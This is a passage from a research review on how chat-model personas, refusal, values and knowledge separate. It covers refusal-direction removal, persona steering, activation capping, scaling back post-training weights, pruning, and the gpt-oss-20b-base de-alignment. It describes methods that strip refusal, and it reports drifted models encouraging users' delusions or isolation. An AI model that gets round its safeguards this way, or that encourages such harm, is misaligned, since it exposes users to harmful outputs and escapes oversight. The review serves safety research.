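Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, repeated the capability check on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 32 billion weights. As a control, they removed random directions instead of the refusal direction. In both cases, every model's MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of its original level.

An internal state in a model of this size has thousands of dimensions, and the control suggests that removing a random one has little effect on an exam score. An unchanged MMLU score therefore doesn't show that refusal is especially separate from knowledge. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, Nguyen and colleagues could not find a clean refusal direction, and they conclude that their edit removed a substantial amount of harmless behaviour along with refusal. The model's MMLU score still stayed within the same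 2.1%.

The side effects are not always this small. In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) usually removed models' claims about their own identity with little loss in benchmark scores, but the loss from removing refusal varied with the model and the method. The training objective can matter too. Models trained on the same data with different objectives compute refusal in different parts of the network, and pushing their activations toward refusal lowers exam scores much more in some models than in others.

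### The Assistant Axis

Refusal is only one trait of the assistant character, and the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues published in January 2026, captures more of it. For each of three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), the axis is the difference between the average default activation and the average activation over the 275 roles.

Lu and colleagues had reason to think that this difference reflects how the models represent characters and is more than a product of the subtraction. They first searched for the directions along which the role averages vary most. The direction with the most variation runs from characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan to characters such as an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant. It points roughly the same way as the Assistant Axis, and the roles fall along it in a very similar order in all three models, with correlations above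 0.92. The default assistant is almost at one end of this direction, but well inside the range of the other characters on the next nine.

The directions along which roles differ also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the response. That would make it possible for a model to change character and keep its facts, but share of variation is a crude guide, since a small component can still strongly affect the output.

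To test what the axis controls, Lu and colleagues steered the models' activations along it while the models answered questions about themselves. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally adopt while still calling themselves an AI. When a user asked Qwen, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After some steering away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steered in the role of a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

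The models replaced the assistant with different characters. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma tended to use non-human names, and Llama did each equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma also shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. Self-description therefore seems to change at weaker steering than style does. The questions in this test were all about identity, so the answers don't show how well a model claiming to be an economist from São Paulo could still answer questions about economics.

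Lu and colleagues also tested how steering affects responses to prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to these prompts 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of request without a role. Steering toward the assistant character reduced the rate considerably, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to a harmless alternative. They only occasionally refused. Steering away from the assistant character raised the rate slightly, and output quality declined when the steering was strong.

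Distance from the assistant only roughly predicts harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then made a harmful request, the model's position on the axis correlated moderately with its rate of harmful answers. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. A model can therefore lose the assistant's identity and stay harmless, depending on which character replaces it.

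The near-identical dimensions of character in base Gemma 2 27B suggest that much of this structure existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues also added the chat models' axes to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them continue the words "My job is to". The base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis mainly reflects helpful human characters from pretraining and that post-training added associations such as being an AI. If so, steering a chat model away from the assistant moves it to another character learned in pretraining, rather than turning it back into a base model with no fixed role.

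### Drift and activation capping

A chat model can also move away from the assistant character without any edit to its activations. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near their default character when helping with coding and writing. They moved away from it in conversations about emotional troubles or the model's own nature, and in some of these conversations a model encouraged the user's delusions or isolation.

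Ordinary questions could return a model to the assistant character. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped. The user then asked practical how-to questions, and the model returned to its normal range. It had consistently given unethical information earlier in the conversation, but it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Exam questions are similarly bounded tasks, so a benchmark may elicit the assistant character even in a model that behaves quite differently in other conversations.

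Lu and colleagues used the axis to prevent drift, with a method they call activation capping. For a state h, the axis v scaled to length 1 and a lower limit τ, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's projection onto the axis. If the projection is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, which is about the average for default responses. They applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

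Capping cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), or EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the best setting after comparing many on these same tests, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new ones. Capping also keeps the model close to the assistant character, and knowledge could still suffer when a model moves far from that character.

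### How refusal depends on the persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026), Zhong and Li tested how changing a model's character affects refusal. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward a compliant character and gave them 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

However, only 42% of Llama's steered answers clearly got past refusal. Another 56% were degenerate, a category that covers incoherent text and partial leaks of harmful information. A measure that counts only refusals would not distinguish between these two groups.

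The compliant direction also differs from the reverse of the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the compliant and refusal directions is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. Both directions are nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with similarities between −0.12 and 0.13. A model can therefore become more compliant without moving much along the axis that separates the assistant from other characters.

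To test whether the compliant direction caused the loss of refusal, Zhong and Li removed it while the steering was on. Removing it at the layer where they had added it brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, but that largely cancels the steering. Removing it two layers later is a fairer test, because the model has processed it further by then. This restored refusal to 85.9% in Llama, compared with 1.6% when they removed a random direction at the same layer. In Qwen the figures were 75.7% and 32.3%. Removing the direction two layers before the steering had almost no effect, as expected.

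Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction back. In Llama, adding it at an early layer hardly helped, but adding it at two late layers raised the refusal rate to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal and that the compliant character prevents this signal from affecting the answer. The early-layer result is hard to interpret because one automated judge rated 98% of the answers unsafe, while another found almost no usable harmful content in them. Zhong and Li therefore base their main claim on the experiments that removed the compliant direction.

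A compliant character can be expected to refuse less, especially since the material used to extract the direction included a request for facts with no warnings or caveats. The paper therefore shows only that a disposition to comply can override refusal in two fairly small models, which is a narrower finding than its title suggests. Lu and colleagues' role-play results give some support to the broader claim, because the character changed in many different ways and the models still often gave harmful answers.

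Refusal appears to depend on the assistant character more than the character depends on refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal and saw little change in how a model otherwise talked, but when Zhong and Li changed one aspect of character, most refusals disappeared. Better measurements of tone and self-description after refusal is removed would strengthen this comparison.

### Values that begin in pretraining

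Most chat models acquire their assistant character after pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues put part of that character into the pretraining text and then tested how well it held up.

Minder and colleagues started from a constitution, a written set of principles for the assistant. They used a language model to write short first-person reflections on passages from about 10% of the pretraining documents in light of these principles. Each reflection followed a special marker that would later open the assistant's turn in a chat. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations written in the same voice, so that the chat assistant would take on the character from the reflections. They call this step persona binding.

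Minder and colleagues' main experiment used models with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Some models were trained on reflections from the start, some only during midtraining, some at both stages and some never. All went through the same post-training. The researchers then tested values by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to fixed answers to questions about the constitution and to moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. They tested refusals separately, by having the models reply to eight sets of harmful requests and attacks.

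Early reflections had a large effect on values. Models trained on them from the start followed the constitution more closely and ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. In the dilemmas, models trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than models trained on them only in midtraining. The gap was about 4 points in smaller models with less pretraining, so the advantage may grow with scale. For resistance to attacks, however, reflections in midtraining alone worked at least as well as reflections from the start.

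The early values showed up fully only after matching post-training. When Minder and colleagues kept the same prompts but used the original answers from existing datasets, most of the advantage in the dilemmas disappeared. But some effect of pretraining remained. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited such articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never did.

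Minder and colleagues then tested the finished models with the refusal direction suppressed and, separately, with the special marker for the assistant's turn replaced by the ordinary word "assistant". Replacing the marker leaves the weights alone but removes the cue that the models had learned in post-training. Both changes broke refusal in all the models, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance to attacks. Minder and colleagues suggest that these models may represent harmful behaviour more clearly, which would also make that representation easier to target with an edit.

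Values were more robust than refusal and barely changed when the marker changed. Suppressing the refusal direction did weaken them, but models with reflections from the start kept their lead over the others. Capability scores stayed the same. Changing one marker in the template, without editing the model's internals, can therefore change refusal with little effect on values or knowledge.

Some of the contrast between refusals and values comes from the scoring. In most of the attack tests, a model failed if any one of five replies complied. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of complying, the model fails about 10% of the time. If the chance per reply rises to 20%, the model fails 67% of the time. The values test does not amplify changes in this way. Scoring both traits by probabilities would show how much of the difference remains.

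Two further experiments support the same conclusion, however. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. A few percent sharply improved resistance to attacks, but even large shares did little to improve the models' values. They also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Success rates for a set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Values also weakened, but they remained stronger in the models with early reflections. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely prevented both effects.

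### Which parts of the persona come apart

The best evidence that the persona has separate parts concerns values and refusal. Models trained on reflections from the start of pretraining had better values than models trained on them only in midtraining, but were somewhat less resistant to attacks. This pattern of double dissociation is evidence against a single underlying strength of alignment, although the models were small and the difference in resistance was modest.

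Arditi and colleagues edited a model so that it lost its refusals but kept its conversational manner. No one has yet shown the reverse, a model that drops the assistant's tone and format but refuses as reliably as before. Such a model may be hard to produce by steering, because changing a model's character often affects refusal too. Role-play offers a partial example, since a model can speak as an angel and remain mostly harmless.

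A model's self-description is easier to change. A role and some steering are enough to make a model claim a human name and birthplace. The demon and angel examples show that dropping the assistant identity does not determine how a model will behave. Asking a model who it is therefore reveals little about whether it will refuse requests, and its refusals are a poor guide to its values. Refusal is the easiest of these traits to count and, in most of these experiments, the easiest to break.

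## Undoing the post-training update in the weights

An activation edit targets one trait at a time, whereas a weight edit can scale back the whole post-training update Δ at once. If θ_base stands for the weights of the base model, a model with part of its post-training removed has the weights

θ(α) = θ_base + αΔ, with α between 0 and 1.

Setting α = 1 gives the chat model, and α = 0 gives the base model. Anyone with both sets of weights can build the models in between without training, because each new weight is a weighted average of the corresponding base and chat weights.

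Scaling Δ in this way tests how much of the update a behaviour needs. Dropping or coarsening most of Δ's entries while keeping its overall strength tests how precisely the update has to be stored. Adding Δ to a different version of the base model tests whether the update still works on weights it wasn't trained with.

### A fact and a refusal under the same scaling

Suppose that a model's choice between two answers depends on a margin, the log-probability of one answer minus that of its rival. In the base model, the correct answer to a factual question leads its rival by 3.0, and after post-training it leads by 3.5. For a harmful request, refusal trails compliance by 2 in the base model and leads by 4 afterwards. If both margins change linearly with α, they are

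fact: 3.0 + 0.5α

refusal: −2 + 6α

The refusal margin reaches zero at α = 1/3:

| α | Fact margin | Refusal margin | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.33 | 3.17 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 3.13 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0 | 3.00 | −2.0 | 12% |

The last column applies if the model picks between refusing and complying at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A model that always picks the more probable option refuses every time above α = 1/3 and never below it. In both cases, the correct fact remains much more probable than the alternatives at every value of α.

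When α is 0.25, the refusal disappears and the fact survives, even though nothing in the example is stored separately. α scales the whole update, and both margins could depend on every weight. The refusal disappears because it was the less likely response before post-training, whereas the fact already had a secure margin. An experimenter who saw this result might wrongly conclude that the model stores persona and knowledge in different places.

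By the same logic, scaling Δ back should undo any answer that post-training reversed, including a factual one. If the correct answer trails by 1 in the base model and leads by 2 after post-training, its margin is −1 + 3α, and the model loses the correct answer when α falls to 1/3, the same point at which it loses the refusal.

Post-training can also lower a fact's margin, and removing some of the post-training would then help. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared a base model that completed sentences with its instruction-tuned version, which answered through a chat interface. The base model scored 0.116 higher and did better on every type of fact, even though the tuned model had a detailed prompt with examples and yes-or-no follow-up questions. The models differed in interface as well as weights, so some of the gap may come from the chat format.

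### Models between base and chat

The most detailed measurements come from Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They blended the base and post-trained versions of several Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models and of Llama 3.1 8B, in steps of one tenth. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight line gave nearly the same results. These are the scores for Gemma 3 12B:

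| α | MMLU-Pro | MATH, hardest level | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 43.2 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 52.9 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

ToxiGen measures toxicity, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

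Removing half of the update lowers the model's IFEval score by 30 points and raises its MMLU-Pro exam score by four. This resembles the worked example, in which the model's conduct changes but it keeps its knowledge. However, the mathematics score also falls, by 13 points when the first half is removed and by another 27 when the rest is, so removing the update affects more than conduct.

The MMLU-Pro score is also higher with part of the update than with none or all of it. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, it peaks at 51.9 with half of the update, compared with 49.4 for the base model and 47.8 for the chat model. A researcher who checked only this score would conclude that removing half of the update had improved the model.

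Scores on ToxiGen, a safety test, change most abruptly. Removing a tenth of the update erases about two thirds of Gemma's gain on the test. Qwen2.5 7B falls from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. Scores on WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge, hardly change in Gemma and rise from 58.4 to 62.1 in Qwen, so the models keep this knowledge even as their ToxiGen scores fall sharply.

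This drop may partly be an artefact. Over the same last tenth of the path, the IFEval score rises from 39.2 to 73.0 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.8 to 71.4 in Qwen2.5 7B, far more than in any earlier step. Sudden changes at the same point on unrelated tests could mean that the evaluation set-up changed too, for example if only the released chat models ran with their chat templates.

Hu and colleagues say that no blend is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. This is nearly true in their results, but the Qwen blends score one to three points below the base model on ToxiGen, and some score up to two points above it on WMDP.

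They also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% before post-training to over 90% after it, without a matching gain in accuracy. Post-training therefore widened the margins of wrong answers as well as right ones, a change that accuracy doesn't measure.

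Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, counted refusals along the path from Llama-2 7B to its chat version, which Hu and colleagues did not do. They used 80 harmful requests and a program that searched the responses for typical refusal phrases. With the chat template, models close to the chat end were as safe as the chat model. The worked example predicts such a flat stretch, because a shrinking margin has no visible effect until it reaches zero.

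When Peng and colleagues gave the base model the chat template, it also responded to some requests by repeating the system prompt, and the program wrongly counted these responses as refusals. Refusal counts near the base end of the path can therefore be too high.

An average over many prompts can change more gradually, because each prompt has its own margin. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) moved a model's weights from a version trained with a weaker safety method towards one trained with a stronger method. The success rate of attacks fell slowly along the way, and accuracy on harmless inputs held steady.

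When asked to choose among options at random with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, post-trained models tend to give the same answer almost every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied this side effect of post-training by scaling Δ. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 at α = 0 to 0.85 at α = 1, and to 0.95 when they strengthened the update to α = 1.25. In OLMo-2 7B, it rose less, from 0.40 to 0.48 and then 0.55 at the same three settings.

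The prompt was the same at every α, so the change must come from the weights. When Jang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a whole list of draws at once, both its base and post-trained versions came fairly close to the target proportions, so post-training had not erased this information. They checked this only for the two endpoints, and the sweep over α did not test refusal or factual knowledge.

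### Where the linear assumption fails

A margin m changes linearly only if the update is small enough for a first-order approximation:

m(θ_base + αΔ) ≈ m(θ_base) + α · (∇m · Δ)

Here ∇m measures how strongly the margin responds to each weight. But each changed layer passes a changed state to the next layer, which has also changed. These effects multiply, which adds terms in α², α³ and so on.

Jang and colleagues' figures for Qwen show the curvature. If one converts the average probabilities to log-odds, the scale on which the worked example is linear, about 63% of the change between the base and chat models happens in the last quarter of the path. This estimate is rough because it starts from averages over five tasks, but it is well above the 25% that a straight line would give.

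The linear assumption fails when α goes far above 1. At α = 2, the worked example predicts a fact margin of 4.0, which would make the fact more secure than at any smaller α. But when Hu and colleagues doubled the update in Gemma 3 12B, the model lost knowledge that both the base model and the chat model have. Its MMLU-Pro score fell to 11.6, close to guessing among ten options. Its score on the hardest MATH problems fell to 0.6, and its IFEval score fell to 10.3, below the base model's.

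Models between the two endpoints still work. *Thinking at the Right Size* (Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on ordinary text along such paths and found no sharp barrier. A particular behaviour could still change abruptly even if the average loss changes smoothly.

Moving the weights in directions other than Δ produces a different pattern. Peng and colleagues added random noise of increasing size to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Refusals held up to a certain distance from the original weights and then collapsed almost all at once, while general performance declined gradually from the start. The models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing.

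If the refusal margins for most harmful requests reach zero at about the same distance, refusal should drop in a step. Before the step, noise reduces the model's general ability somewhat but does not measurably reduce refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed refusal with almost no loss of ability. Together, the two results suggest a double dissociation, though the loss of ability at small noise levels is slight and counting refusals does not detect margins that have shrunk but are still positive.

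### Thinning out the update

DARE, a method from 2024, randomly drops most of Δ. Each entry δ survives with probability 1 − p, and the method divides the survivors by 1 − p:

δ′ = δ / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise

With p = 0.9, one entry in ten remains and is ten times as large, so δ′ still equals δ on average. Many of the random errors cancel because each layer sums thousands of products of weights and activations, and the update keeps roughly its original strength.

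A chat model that still works after this procedure has lost most of the entries of Δ but kept most of Δ's effect. In the worked example, dropping 90% of the entries and rescaling the rest leaves the refusal margin near 4. Dropping them without rescaling is roughly equivalent to setting α = 0.1, which gives a margin of −1.4, so the model complies. Only dropping without rescaling counts here as removing post-training.

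Hu and colleagues also blended models using a variant called DARE-TIES. At α = 0.5, Gemma 3 12B scored 43.3 on MMLU-Pro, 42.0 on MATH and 45.7 on IFEval, all within two points of the ordinary blend. At α = 0.9, it scored 50.6 on MATH, compared with 55.1 for the ordinary blend, so thinning the update lowers performance somewhat. Of these tests, only IFEval is relevant to assistant conduct.

BitDelta, also from 2024, keeps every entry but stores only its sign, along with one shared size s for each weight matrix:

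Δ′ = s · sign(Δ), where s starts as the average absolute value of the entries

BitDelta stores the post-training update in about one bit per weight, or less than a gigabyte for a model with 7 billion weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs that store the training data instead are far shorter. BitDelta shows that the exact size of each weight's change matters little. Like DARE, it is designed to preserve the chat model, so a good score after compression doesn't show what the model would keep if its post-training were removed.

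### Pruning

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, which removes whatever pretraining stored in them along with the post-training update. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small share of the weights in chat models matters a lot for refusing harmful requests but little for other tasks. Removing those weights made the models much less safe and left their general abilities mostly intact.

This is better evidence for some separation than scaling Δ can give, because it identifies particular weights. However, the search selected weights that mattered for safety and excluded those that mattered for general tasks, which biased it towards finding a separation. The result shows that such weights exist, but refusal may also depend on many weights that it shares with other abilities.

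Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, used pruning to bring out a persona. They ran a few hundred to a few thousand examples of a character's answers through a model and gave each weight a score:

S_ij = |w_ij| · A_j

Here w_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and A_j is the average size of input j's activation on the character's examples. For each output, they kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero, without training the model. A second version compares two opposite characters and favours weights whose inputs differ between them.

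In Llama-2 13B, pruning worked better than prompting but not quite as well as fine-tuning. On a test of a power-seeking persona, the best pruned version scored 56.5%, compared with 41.0% for a prompt that described the persona and 64.0% for fine-tuning. On a test about identifying hallucinations, the scores were 96.0%, 58.5% and 97.5% respectively.

The "subnetworks" that Ye and colleagues found for opposite personality types were less separate than the term suggests. The sets of weights kept for introverts and extroverts differed in an average of 1.34% of positions, and the sets for two other pairs of traits differed in less than 1%. Switching between similar types often failed, and in those cases the internal states of the pruned models were almost identical near the output.

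Models that share most of their weights can thus differ measurably in persona. This is compatible with the worked example, where a behaviour changes when a margin crosses zero and needs no region of its own. The persona scores don't measure how much factual knowledge the pruned models kept, which matters because pruning a weight removes its pretrained value as well as the post-training change to it.

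### Transplanting the update

A chat vector is another name for Δ when someone adds it to a different model. Huang and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. They took the difference between a chat version of Llama and its base model and added it to a Llama base model adapted to Chinese, which gave that model conversational abilities without a new round of post-training. If θ_new is the adapted base model, the result is

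θ_new + Δ

This works only if Δ still has its effect after the weights it is added to have changed. A successful transplant shows that the update doesn't depend on the exact state of the base model, but not that Δ contains only manner, since the transplant also transfers the abilities that came with post-training.

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues transferred a weight change in the other direction, from a base model to post-trained ones. They removed about half the layers of a Qwen3 4B base model, trained it to recover, and recorded how this training changed its weights. They then added the change to shortened versions of three post-trained Qwen3 models. On the mathematics tests, these models performed comparably to models that had each gone through their own recovery training.

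The models that reason before answering did somewhat worse on IFEval. Inspection showed that the transplant often led them to write a malformed version of the tag that ends their reasoning. The scoring program reads only what comes after that tag, so it counted this formatting error as a failure to follow instructions. Scores remained strong on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that doesn't depend on the tag.

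### Adding knowledge to a finished assistant

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, used the same arithmetic to teach an assistant new facts. Further training on plain documents tends to wear away a chat model's ability to follow instructions. They therefore trained the base model on the documents, recorded the change Δ_K, and added it to the post-trained model:

θ_base + Δ + βΔ_K

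They tried four values of β between 0.25 and 1 and chose the best on separate validation questions. The documents were two IBM technical manuals and ten long general-interest articles. The training data also included some generated questions and answers, amounting to half as many words as the documents. A language model then judged the answers the assistants gave without access to the documents:

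| Model and documents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first manual | 53.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral 7B, second manual | 27.5% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B, articles | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first manual | 52.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second manual | 26.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, articles | 4.1% | 12.7% |

The assistants clearly learned some of what was in the articles, but far from all of it. Mistral still got about three quarters of the questions about them wrong. The standard errors are mostly between one and three points, and in a small check the judge agreed with human raters on 84% of such answers.

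Simple addition needed an extra step because the base model had not learned to use certain tokens that post-training introduces, such as the markers of the chat template. Before training the base model on the documents, Bhushan and colleagues gave it the post-trained model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. Without this step, a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights correctly answered 11.8% of the questions about the first manual, down from 18.4% before it learned anything new. With this step, it correctly answered 25.4%.

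In Mistral, a plain chat vector, which lacks both the embedding swap and the tuned β, did almost as well on the first manual, with 71.5%, but scored only 11.7% on the articles, below the unmodified assistant. Knowledge and post-training updates can therefore interfere with each other, even when they come from separate training runs.

The assistant largely kept its general abilities. After Llama learned the first manual, its average over five benchmarks went from 19.85 to 19.84. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 37.8 to 38.1, and its score on difficult mathematics fell from 17.5 to 17.1. The largest loss was two points, on a test of reasoning over long stories. Mistral also became better at using passages supplied with a question. When the passages contained the answer, its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 92.1%.

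Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the method preserves instruction following, but none of the five benchmarks tests it directly, as IFEval would have. They also did not test refusals, tone or self-description. The results therefore show that an assistant can gain facts and still answer questions, but not whether it keeps the rest of its persona.

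## Training a chat model back toward its base model

Scaling down the post-training update requires the base model's weights, which developers do not always publish. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 only in post-trained form. Getting something like a base version of such a model requires training it further.

### gpt-oss-20b-base

Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, did this with the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, by training it on about 20,000 ordinary web documents (VentureBeat, 2025). The update had about 60 million trained numbers, 0.3% as many as the model's 21 billion weights. Morris's argument was LIMA's in reverse: if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small change should be enough to bring back the old behaviour.

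Training the model back toward its base model could remove abilities as well as personality. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and science problems to teach it to reason step by step and use tools. According to OpenAI, these methods also gave it a personality similar to that of the models in ChatGPT.

After Morris's training, the model continued plain text again. Morris published it under the username jxm, and the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base* includes sample outputs. When asked its name, the model wrote as Tiffani, a 19-year-old who loves to sing. It continued "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, about the president of Peru and the number of ounces in a pound, and answered none of them. A benchmark that searches the output for "Paris" would count this as a failure, even if the model still gives Paris a much higher probability than Lyon.

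The model also gave instructions that the original would refuse to give, such as how to build a weapon. But traces of the post-training remained. When a prompt was written as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes still replied like a polite chatbot. This is weak evidence by itself, since URIAL's prompt had the same effect on true base models. VentureBeat reported that the model could still carry out reasoning tasks when given the original chat template, with some loss in quality, which is stronger evidence. The web documents contained no chat markers, so training on them probably did little to change how the model responds to those markers. Morris seems mainly to have removed the model's tendency to treat every text as a conversation.

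In a short test, the model reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word. It had probably memorised them in pretraining and kept them through both later rounds of training. The three failures are harder to interpret, because the model may never have memorised those passages.

Critics objected that this was not the original base model, and Morris clarified the claim. Morris had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", not its weights. If ε is the change that Morris's training made, the new model has the weights

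θ_base + Δ + ε

Recovering the weights would require ε to be close to −Δ, so that the two changes cancel. That is very unlikely here, because ε affects only a few parts of the network. Recovering the distribution requires only that the new model give each next token about the same probability as the base model, and many different sets of weights can do that. Two models can also give similar probabilities on web pages but different ones on chats. The size of the error is unknown because measuring it would require the base model, which OpenAI kept private.

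Neither the model card nor VentureBeat gives any capability scores. jxm writes only that performance with the chat template is probably somewhat worse "across the board". CodeSOTA's benchmark results page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, lists an average of 48.9% on a Polish-language leaderboard but no score for the original model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model's behavior changed, but little evidence of how much knowledge it kept.

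### Elasticity

To explain why a little training can undo so much post-training, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a model as a way of compressing text: the better it predicts a dataset, the fewer bits the dataset takes up. Suppose that one model has to compress three datasets: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller post-training data D₂ and an even smaller set of later examples D₃. The model has to fit the pooled distribution

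p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

where |D| is the size of a dataset and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the separate distributions. Because D₁ is so large, the pooled distribution looks mostly like pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues then work out how compression of D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows. With k = |D₁| / |D₂|, their theorem is that

change for D₂ ≈ constant × k × change for D₁

If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as post-training data, training on a few new examples should disturb the model's fit to the post-training data on the order of 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

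"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares pretraining and post-training to two springs joined end to end. Each spring's stiffness represents the size of the dataset used in that stage. The same force acts on both springs, so one that is 1,000 times as stiff stretches a thousandth as far. Because the pretraining dataset is much larger, a force that barely stretches the pretraining spring can stretch the post-training spring a long way.

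Elasticity in this account consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution when someone tries to align it. Rebound means that the more thoroughly a model has been post-trained, the faster it returns towards that distribution when training reverses direction.

### Forward and inverse alignment

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by asking whether a model moves back through its training more easily than it moves forward. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B) on each of three datasets, saved a checkpoint after each third of the data, and had each checkpoint answer new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward alignment) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (inverse alignment).

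Inverse alignment had a lower training loss than forward alignment in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and last checkpoints, the loss averaged 0.218 for inverse alignment and 0.259 for forward alignment. The gap was largest for Llama-3 8B on a set of general instructions (0.227 against 0.323) and smallest for Llama-2 7B on TruthfulQA (0.1719 against 0.1721).

The results are strikingly consistent, but the two losses come from different texts. An earlier checkpoint may write answers that are easier to predict, so any model would reach a lower loss on them. Training one unrelated model on both sets of answers would show how much of the gap this explains. The experiment also doesn't test a return to the base model, since even the first checkpoint has had a third of the fine-tuning.

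To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, which were either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. Models trained on more positive examples started out better than those with fewer, but they declined faster during the negative training and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained distribution.

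The pattern was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, as the theory predicts. It also appeared when the researchers trained the models on negative reviews first. Elasticity, if it is real, therefore applies to any late training, good or bad, so "resisting alignment" is a misleading name for it.

The share of favourable reviews may have levelled off simply because it cannot fall below zero. Training on unsafe answers may also move a model toward those answers rather than back toward its pretrained state. The experiment scored the models' outputs but did not measure how far the models were from the base model, so it cannot show which of these happened. The finding that more positive training leads to a worse final result is harder to explain in these ways.

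### What the theory assumes

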